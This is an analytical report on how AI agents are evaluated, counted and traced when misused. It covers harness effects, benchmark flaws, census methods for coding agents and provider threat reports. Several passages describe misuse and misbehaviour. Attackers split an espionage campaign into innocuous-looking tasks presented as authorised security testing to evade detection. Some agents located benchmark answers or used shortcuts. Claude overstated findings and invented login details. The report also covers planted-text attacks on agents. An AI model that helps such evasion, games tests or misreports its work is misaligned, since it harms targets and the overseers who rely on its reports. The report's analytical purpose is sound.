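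Better models also do more within the same harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of a set of coding tasks in the SWE-agent harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 solved 73.2%. Changing the harness made less difference to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% in a minimal harness and 77.6% in a much fuller one. When models are generations apart and the harnesses are all competent, the model probably makes more difference than the harness.

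None of these results gives the risk of a finished agent. For an attack through planted text, that risk is roughly a product of three probabilities:

risk = chance the text reaches the model × chance it fools the model × chance the agent can act on it

Threat snapshots measure only the chance that malicious text fools the model. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often a poisoned document would reach the model, and that the surrounding software can restrict what the agent does. Suppose that attackers fool agent A's model 10% of the time and agent B's model 30% of the time, but agent A issues refunds by itself while agent B only drafts them for a person to approve. A ranking of models would favour agent A's, although agent B is probably safer. The tests in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also showed how much an agent's permissions can matter.

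### What happens when only the harness changes

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues argued that agent benchmarks rewarded accuracy, ignored cost, and confused the needs of people who build models with those of people who choose products. The Princeton group then set up its own leaderboard, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. Fair comparisons had been rare until then, because researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

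Agents did better in a specialised harness than in a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of 50 software repairs. GPT-5 solved 46% of the repairs in the specialised harness and 12% in the general one. On web tasks, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so testing in only one of them would have favoured one company's models.

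One example of the harness's effect compares two runs on the web tasks that cost $171 and $1,577 but differed by only two percentage points in accuracy. The cheaper run used GPT-5 in SeeAct, and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse. Since the models also differed, the harness may explain only part of the ninefold difference in cost.

A clearer case came in December 2025, when Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, told the Princeton team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench Hard in Anthropic's Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page give results for four models:

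| Model | In CORE-Agent, Princeton's harness | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. An evaluator who tested the models only in CORE-Agent would have underestimated Opus 4.5 by almost half. The team is unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

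In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They ran three models on 100 coding tasks in three harnesses, from a minimal one with no retries or checks to a full one that checks each step and can return to an earlier state. Changing the harness for a given model changed the score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a given harness changed it by 2.5 to 5.

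Both ranges partly reflect the design of the experiment. The researchers picked models close together on a public leaderboard, and their minimal harness lacked features that a working product normally has. They also report that the models' ranking often changed when the harness changed, but some of these changes depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one result out of 200.

Starace ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. On the harder questions, changing the harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The figure for Opus excludes runs affected by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the others, which may explain some of the gap. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one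 gained the most from an elaborate harness on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on the harness.

The best evidence on the other side is METR (2026), which compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's own general-purpose harnesses on long software tasks and found no statistically significant difference for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples. Quadrupling the tokens available to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also made little difference.

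These findings are consistent if a harness matters most when it is weak or unsuited to the model. METR compared competent harnesses, whereas most of the largest gaps in the other studies involve a harness that is minimal, general-purpose, or written for older models. The refund firm's harness might be good or bad, and none of these studies tested a harness written by a small firm.

### Why agents are easier to rank than models

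Leaderboards often present their results as facts about models. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used the Princeton data to estimate how well a ranking would hold up with different tasks or harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents (a particular model in a particular harness) scored between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

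For models, the calculation is:

reliability = M / (M + T/tasks + H/harnesses + N/(tasks × harnesses))

M is how much the models really differ. T is how much their relative performance depends on the choice of tasks, H is how much it depends on the choice of harness, and N is the remaining noise. A harness that helps every model equally does not change the ranking, so it adds nothing to H.

Adding tasks reduces the effect of T and N but not of H. If M and H are both 1 and the evaluator has two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. Six harnesses would raise that limit to 0.86. In the Princeton data, unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of the model ranking. On the web tasks, they would raise it from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

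Evaluators can still learn about models if they vary the conditions. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their adjusted ranking also agreed better with four other agent benchmarks than a simple average of scores did (a rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46), though each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models. The full set of tests cost over $47,000, and they calculate that a better-balanced set would be about as reliable for about $19,000.

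A regulator can afford that, and it supports testing a few models in several harnesses. It would help the refund firm less, because the firm needs to know what share of refunds its agent gets wrong, and Hardy and colleagues found that actual scores are much less reliable than rankings.

### How a benchmark can mislead

A benchmark can also give the wrong score for the agent it tests. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a checklist that mainly covers whether an agent can pass a task only if it has the ability being tested, and whether the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. They found that τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, counted empty replies as successes on some tasks, and that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The refund firm might well have chosen this benchmark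 because it resembles the firm's work.

Graders can also be too strict. The score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on CORE-Bench rose from 78% to 95% after the Princeton team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth that had become impossible. Many of these errors had gone unnoticed while the best agents scored about 20%. More capable agents exposed them by solving tasks in ways the grading did not allow for.

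Some agents find a benchmark's answers instead of working them out, and without activity logs their successes would look genuine. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs from their runs and found eight cases in which an agent had located the answers online. They also found that one of τ-bench's own harnesses included examples from the test, and discarded its results after paying for the runs.

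Shortcuts can also inflate an agent's score. *BAITBENCH* compared each agent's score on data it could see with its score on data held back. Accuracy typically dropped by 25 percentage points in the 135 runs that a judge had marked as using a shortcut, and by half a point in the 689 other runs. Held-back data are therefore a good defence, but a firm that reads only a published score may not know whether the evaluators used any.

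Scores also tend to omit costs. On one science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price. Paying for extra reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found no improvement in 21 of their 36 comparisons.

An average score also counts all mistakes equally. A web agent gets zero whether it gives no answer or leaks the user's credit card number. In the Princeton logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. For the refund firm, refusing 5% of valid refunds would be a nuisance, but sending 5% of refunds to strangers could ruin the business.

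### Success once and success every time

A firm whose agent handles the same kind of request every day needs it to succeed repeatedly. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. However, an average of 90% can conceal quite different patterns when customers make the same request eight times:

| Pattern behind the 90% average | Average chance of eight successes on the same request |
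|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| Half the requests always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time | 58% |
| Nine requests in ten always succeed and one never does | 90% |

The last pattern is the easiest to manage, because the firm can find the requests that always fail and send them to a person. When failures are random, the firm has to check everything.

The harness can change these numbers even if the model stays the same. If it detected every failure and retried once, the success rate would rise from 90% to 99%, and the chance of eight successes in a row would rise to 92%. A real harness would miss some failures, and a retry could issue the same refund twice. On three of the Princeton benchmarks, agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Checking may not explain the whole difference, since easy tasks may also be easier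 to check.

Published results seldom include repeated runs, which show how much scores vary by chance. Hardy and colleagues found few cases in the Princeton data where anyone had run the same model and harness on the same task more than once. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses, running each combination once on each of 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's score by four tasks, but chance alone could move a score by about two.

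### From tests to real work

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express an agent's ability in familiar units. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs each model about eight times on each of roughly 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

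Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates of how long tasks take people are least certain for the long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

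*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is the latest update and came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

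Data from inside OpenAI also show that an agent's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models. The writer Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. His warning is fair, but OpenAI estimated the human working times itself, so its hours may not match METR's.

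The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work by testing agents on real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's work still falls short of a professional's on more than half of the projects.

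Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of public benchmarks. Models with similar public scores can therefore differ this much on one employer's work, so the refund firm should be wary of choosing a model by those scores.

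The strongest argument for testing models comes from hacking. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents extra access at the start. The result is therefore an estimate of what someone could do with such a model in conditions that favour the attacker, and a regulator needs that estimate before thousands of agents use the model. It can still be too low, since a better harness may reveal more ability, as Claude Code did with Opus 4.5.

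| Test | What the refund firm could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Whether a model can cope with long software tasks | How often its own agent would pay a wrong refund |
| Remote Labor Index | How often a model can match a professional on a whole project | Whether a cheaper model would be good enough for short, repetitive requests |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | That models with equal benchmark scores can differ at work | Which model would do better in its own harness |
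| UK AI Security Institute's network | What an attacker might do to its systems with such a model | What an agent with only a mailbox and a refund tool might do |

### An experiment that would settle the question

Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models in two harnesses on the same tasks, with everything else held constant. This can show whether the harness matters in a particular case, but not whether regulators can skip testing thousands of agents. Public scores are not enough to settle that question either. Gao and colleagues found published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, for only 11 of the 50 agents they tracked.

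A better experiment would use agents that small firms have built. Researchers could recruit 20 such firms, copy each one's systems into a safe test environment, and write 50 tasks based on its real work. They would run each agent with four models, five times per task, and record harmful actions as well as successes. Each firm would need time to adapt its harness to the new models, because otherwise the original model would have an unfair advantage.

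Before the runs, the researchers would predict each agent's results twice, first using only its model's scores on public tests, then adding a short description of the agent, including its tools, permissions and the steps that need approval. If the model's scores alone predicted most of the differences between agents' results, testing a few models would be enough. If the description made the predictions much better, regulators could combine model tests with public documentation. If both predictions failed, each important agent would need its own test.

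This would take 20,000 runs. At the Princeton leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per run, model usage would cost around $37,000, though longer tasks would cost more. Most of the effort would go into building the test environments. Kapoor and colleagues say that, before they built their software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, so setting up tests for 20 firms might take one person 20 weeks. Firms that volunteer are likely to be more careful than average, which would make small firms' agents look better than they are.

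The refund firm could test its own agent without waiting for this experiment. Running 50 typical requests eight times each in a copy of its system would cost roughly $740 at the same average price. The firm would then know how often its agent pays the wrong person, at least on requests like these.

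## How much agent activity does each method see?

A regulator that has tested the main models still needs to know how many agents are in use and what they do. Providers' records, public code and tool downloads each show part of this, but nobody knows how large a part. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which leave more public traces than most other kinds. Even for coding agents, two reasonable search methods give almost opposite results for which agents people use.

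### A census of public code

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million public code repositories for traces of twelve coding agents. They used three snapshots of an archive called World of Code, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Most of the traces are in commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, each with an author's name and a short message. They looked for four types of trace and checked samples of the results by hand to measure precision, the share of matches that were correct:

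| Type of trace | Example from December 2024 | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits under its own account | OpenHands, 7,972 commits | 100% | 100% |
| The commit message contains the agent's signature | Replit, 385,668 commits | 75% | 90.5% |
| The developer's name carries a tag such as "(aider)" | Aider, 25,215 commits | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| The project contains a configuration file for the agent, but few or no commits show its use | GitHub Copilot, 92,276 projects | Not checked | 92% |

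The paper gives the number of hand-made labels as 495, although its breakdown adds up to 485. The figures for name tags are based on only 38 labels per snapshot, and some of the errors were people named Claude. As a simple test, the researchers searched the December 2024 snapshot for Claude Code and other agents from 2025, and correctly found none.

A search with high precision can still miss many commits. The first rule for Replit matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, and a corrected rule matched 312,705. For Claude Code, searching for the agent's own account found 28,154 commits, and searching for message signatures as well raised the total to 850,157. The true total is unknown because some commits may have neither the account nor a signature.

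Configuration files reveal users that commits do not, but a file doesn't prove that anyone used the agent. In April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had a commit with a Claude account or signature. The others may have used Claude without its account or signature appearing in a commit, or may never have used it.

The snapshots are less useful for measuring growth. Each covers more repositories than the last, and the paper describes the April 2026 commit counts as cumulative in one place and as covering only December to April in another.

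### Commits and pull requests

Developers often submit work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a separate dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents:

| Agent | Commits | Repositories with commits | Pull requests | Repositories with pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1,127,201 | 85,739 | 50,447 | 14,492 |
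| Claude Code | 850,157 | 17,295 | 5,137 | 1,915 |
| Devin | 215,998 | 7,050 | 29,744 | 4,747 |
| Codex | 843 | 201 | 814,522 | 84,704 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 32,941 | 12,699 |

Codex made 87% of these pull requests but only 0.04% of the commits. Claude Code made 0.6% of the pull requests and 39% of the commits. This is mainly because Codex and Cursor often work in the cloud and submit pull requests, which projects tend to squash into a single commit without the agent's name, while Claude Code usually commits directly and signs its work. The researchers also narrowed their search rule for Codex after a broader one produced false matches, so they may have missed some of its commits.

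The researchers call the two populations nearly disjoint, which is true of Codex but too strong for some of the other agents. The commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests. For Devin, it found 3,657 of the repositories with pull requests, or 77%. For Claude Code, the pull-request search missed 79% of the repositories that the commit search found over the same months, mostly because the pull-request list is much shorter.

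The kinds of work agents appear to do also differ between the lists. New features made up 43% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 29.4% of people's. In commits, Claude Code and two other agents fixed bugs more often than the people on the same projects. The difference also holds for Devin alone. Features made up 45% of its classified pull requests and 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

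Khosravani and Mockus attribute this mainly to how people deploy agents. The unit of counting may explain some of it too. A pull request for a new feature can contain one commit that adds the feature and three that fix mistakes in it, so it would count as one feature in the first list and as mostly fixes in the second. The Devin samples also come from different repositories and periods.

### Estimating what both lists miss

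Biologists have a standard way to estimate a hidden population from two lists, called capture and recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. The formula is:

population ≈ first count × second count / number on both lists

Suppose one search finds 1,000 agents, another finds 800, and 400 appear in both. The estimated total is 1,000 × 800 / 400, or 2,000 agents. Together the searches find 1,400 different agents, so about 600 appear in neither.

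The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change an agent's chance of being on the other. Suppose there are 1,000 desktop agents and 1,000 cloud agents. A commit search finds 500 of the desktop agents and 10 of the cloud agents, while a pull-request search finds 10 of the desktop agents and 500 of the cloud agents. Five agents of each kind appear on both lists. Each list has 510 agents and the overlap is 10, so the formula gives 510 × 510 / 10, or 26,010 agents, when there are actually 2,000.

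Separate estimates for desktop and cloud agents would be correct in this example, because 500 × 10 / 5 is 1,000. But each would depend on only five matches. If chance had produced two matches, the estimate would have been 2,500, and with none the formula would divide by zero.

The census data show the same problem. For Devin, the formula gives about 9,150 repositories, which is at least plausible given the 8,140 on the two lists combined. For Codex, it gives about 460,000. Another table in the paper puts the number of repositories with Codex commits at 102, which would reduce the estimate to about 234,000. Neither Codex estimate is useful, because the few Codex users who leave a signature in their commits may be quite unlike the rest.

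Lists that favour the same agents cause the opposite error, making the estimate too low. A busy project is more likely to appear in both searches, which increases the overlap. Even the figure for Devin may therefore be an underestimate. Agents that leave no trace of either kind don't affect the estimate, even if there are thousands of them.

### Why software's share ranges from 50% to 90%

Sources that cover more than coding agents also disagree. *How are AI agents used?* sets several of them side by side, and Anthropic gives a figure for its own API:

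| Software's share | What the figure counts | Whose activity it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | Tool calls | Customers of Anthropic's API | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| 58% | Tokens | Users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models | May to November 2025 |
| 67% | Published tools, each counted once | Developers who publish MCP servers | November 2024 to February 2026 |
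| 90% | Downloads of MCP servers | People and machines that install servers from two package libraries | November 2024 to February 2026 |

These figures could all be correct, because they measure different things. An invented group of 100 agents, 20 of which write software, could produce all four:

| | 20 coding agents | 80 other agents | Coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 80 | 20% |
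| Tool calls | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| Tokens | 1.12 million | 0.8 million | 58% |
| Different tools | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Downloads | 720 | 80 | 90% |

In this example, each coding agent makes four times as many calls as each of the other agents, and each call uses more tokens because it includes long files. The coding agents also run on temporary machines that download their tools again for each job, while the other agents download theirs once. A different invented group, with 60 coding agents, could produce the same four percentages, so the real figures don't show what share of agents write software.

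The populations differ as well. Anthropic's figure covers one provider's customers, and the download figure omits tools that run on remote servers, which office workers may be more likely to use. In Perplexity's Comet browser, computing and mathematical work accounted for only about 30% of queries. The categories also differ, since the tool and download figures include IT work such as search and security.

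The OpenRouter figure is the weakest evidence about agents. *How are AI agents used?* reports that requests involving tools had reached only about 15% of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so most of the tokens behind the 58% probably came from ordinary exchanges with a model.

Counts of calls, tokens and downloads tend to overstate coding's share of agents, so a small share of activity in finance or health care could represent many agents.

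### Traces that nobody labels

Coding agents may be more common than any of these searches suggest. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, examined 12,794 GitHub projects created after August 2025 and found traces of coding agents in 72% to 76% of them. The same method found traces in 26% to 33% of older projects. Khosravani and Mockus describe this group's earlier work as a search of pull requests, but the group also searches commits and files.

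Agent use has risen quickly in older projects. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share of GitHub projects with traces of coding agents at 15% to 19% in October 2025, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) put it at 22% to 29%.

The figure for new projects is probably too high for GitHub as a whole. The sample includes only projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. An agent can help a young project reach those numbers within months, so new projects that use agents may be overrepresented in the sample.

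But Robbes and colleagues think they missed a lot of agent activity within those projects. Commits that seemed to be entirely human added a median of 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. The researchers consider such a large increase in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them. Users can easily turn off Claude Code's signature, and some other agents may not sign at all. Another possible explanation is that people add code in larger pieces when they start a project.

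Private work is even harder to see. A bank's internal coding agent may never use a public repository, although if the agent runs on a hosted model, the model's provider would still receive its requests.

### Lawful agents that no provider sees

If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no model provider receives data about the agent's activity. Companies may do this for ordinary reasons such as price, privacy or control. A November report for the Republican chairs of two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download such a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

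The report's examples are well-known companies doing legal business. Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, the maker of the coding agent Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A survey that recorded only model names could list Anysphere's model without showing that it was based on Moonshot's.

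Some use of open-weight models is visible to outsiders, because many companies pay a hosting service to run the models for them. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026. OpenRouter cannot count requests to models that companies run on their own machines, and the House report warns that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files for tampering, which suggests that it runs at least some models itself.

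The committees learned these details through seven months of document requests and briefings. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Three companies chosen as examples cannot show how common such use is, and the committee chairs were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models. But use of a self-hosted American model would be just as hard to see, so the counting problem does not depend on the chairs' view of China.

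### A study that could give a usable total

For coding agents, researchers could start by measuring how much the existing searches miss. They could take a random sample of recent commits with no agent trace and ask the developers, in confidence, whether an agent had helped. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one labelled agent commit, such commits made up 6.7% of activity in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. If developers said that agents had helped with 30% of the remaining commits, the true share in those projects would be about 35%.

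Estimating the total number of agents would require a random sample of organisations. Capture-recapture works even when one list is badly skewed, provided the other is a random sample of the whole population. A national statistics office could draw 2,000 organisations from its business register and record every agent they run, including its model, tools and host. Model providers would count the agents in their own records for the same month and check how many of the sampled agents appear there.

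Suppose the organisations in the sample run 1,000 agents, and providers have records of 600 of them. If the providers count 300,000 agents nationally, the total is about 300,000 / 0.6, or 500,000. If the agents were sampled independently, the range would be roughly 475,000 to 525,000, but in practice it would be somewhat wider because agents in the same company tend to be alike. Researchers could also use the sample to estimate what share of agents appear in public code or use downloadable tools, and then use those cheaper sources to update the total between surveys.

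Providers are not ready to do their part. Anthropic cannot yet reliably link API requests into sessions, and it calls for companies to work together on ways to do so that protect privacy. Providers would also need to agree on what counts as one agent, and to recognise when an agent uses two companies' models so that they don't count it twice.

Many organisations do not know who monitors their AI, so a questionnaire would miss agents that employees had set up themselves. The statistics office would have to inspect software and network records at some organisations. It would probably also need a legal power to require participation, because the organisations with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. People who run OpenClaw at home are not on a business register, so counting their agents would require a separate sample of households.

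## Can misuse be traced when attackers run their own agents?

A survey of businesses and households would miss the agents whose owners have the strongest reasons to hide them. Agent IDs would miss them too, because attackers can run agents without IDs. Investigators have to start from the attack and find out who was behind it and whether an agent carried it out. They may learn one without the other. For example, tracing a stolen payment can identify the thief without showing what software the thief used.

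How much they can learn depends largely on whose agent it was and where its model ran:

| Attacker's method | Who receives the agent's prompts | What the target can see |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a provider's model | The provider | Incoming traffic and the damage |
| Runs an open-weight model | Only the attacker, or a hosting company if the attacker rents one | The same |
| Takes over the target's own agent | The target, and the provider of its model | The agent's activity log, if the target keeps one |

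### Attackers who use a provider's model

The best-documented early case of agent misuse is an espionage campaign that the AI Agent Index lists among Claude Code's known incidents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

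The group divided the work into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, and passed them off as authorised security testing. Checking each request separately could therefore miss the attack. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which is a good reason to examine an agent's requests together.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Activity peaked at several operations per second. Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen files, not explaining things to a person.

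The speed of the requests rules out a person typing each one, but a script sending prewritten prompts would be just as fast. Only the prompts and replies can show whether Claude chose the next step, and Anthropic has not released them. Anthropic puts human effort in the whole campaign at 10% to 20%, but it doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person contributed between 1% and 14% of the time. Its claim that software did most of the work is credible, but the percentage is a rough estimate.

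Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as login details that did not work. This was a nuisance for the attackers. It also means that an agent's log may describe a break-in that never happened, so investigators need to check the log against the target's own records.

Outsiders could check very little of this account. Anthropic named no targets and published no technical traces that another organisation could look for in its logs. It sells Claude partly as a tool for cyber defence, so it benefits if readers believe that such attacks are serious and that it catches them. But Anthropic also disclosed the embarrassing fact that attackers used its product to break into organisations before anyone stopped them.

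### What the newer provider reports add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, such as the internet addresses an attacker used. A company that finds one of these addresses in its logs has evidence that the same attacker reached its systems, but not that Claude chose the attacker's commands.

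One case has some outside support. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Microsoft, using different data, had already reported on one of the group's methods in July, but the evidence for Claude's role in it comes only from Anthropic.

Providers can sometimes learn a lot about the people involved. In one case, Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates and found that one was applying for a job at a security company. But the skill shown in an attack is no longer a good clue to who is behind it. Anthropic reports that a lone activist, criminals seeking money and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

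Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, so they do not show what misuse usually looks like. In a separate, broader analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. One group may have used several of these accounts, and the number of accounts that escaped detection is unknown. OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, but each provider can see only the use of its own models.

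Stolen access is a more serious problem for tracing. Software calls a provider's model with an API key, a kind of password linked to a customer's account. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen keys from its customers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with the key owners' own. The provider's account records then point to an innocent customer. The provider can still read what the agent did, but needs other evidence to identify the attacker.

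Unofficial resellers also make misuse harder to trace. One group sold what it described as cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. An attacker who bought this access would be wrong about which model the agent used, and investigators who relied on the attacker's notes would ask the wrong provider for records.

### Attackers who use open-weight models

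The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) about software that uses AI agents to carry out attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen the rise since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to freely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

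The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker would lack. Defenders can therefore use the protections they already know, but a victim cannot tell from the kind of weakness exploited whether an agent was involved.

The agency named ARTEX as the framework attracting the most attention. A developer released ARTEX, a free harness for testing an organisation's own defences, in July 2026. It has no model of its own, so whoever runs it connects one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*).

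The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that they most often used Chinese models, particularly the cheaper DeepSeek ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the bureau attributed this to the models' abilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

This finding does not show that the attackers ran the models themselves. They could have paid DeepSeek or a hosting company to do it. If they did, that company received the prompts and may be able to help investigators, although it may be in a country that does not cooperate with them. It would therefore help if investigators reported where the models ran as well as their names.

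The developer of an open-weight model cannot block requests after release, so it has to reduce the danger beforehand. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still much better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored 33%. Reducing its hacking ability further would not have helped anyone trace attackers.

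### Counting the attackers' software

ARTEX has a dashboard from which people supervise the agents, and many users leave it visible on the internet. Researchers can therefore count copies without seeing a single prompt:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point, a security company | Systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, as of early November | 2,557, of which 1,608 were still publicly accessible |
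| Web-crawl data from 1 June to 24 November | Exposed ARTEX dashboards | 8,427 |
| Infrawatch, another security company | Services running ARTEX or similar frameworks | 10,848, on 8,105 machines |

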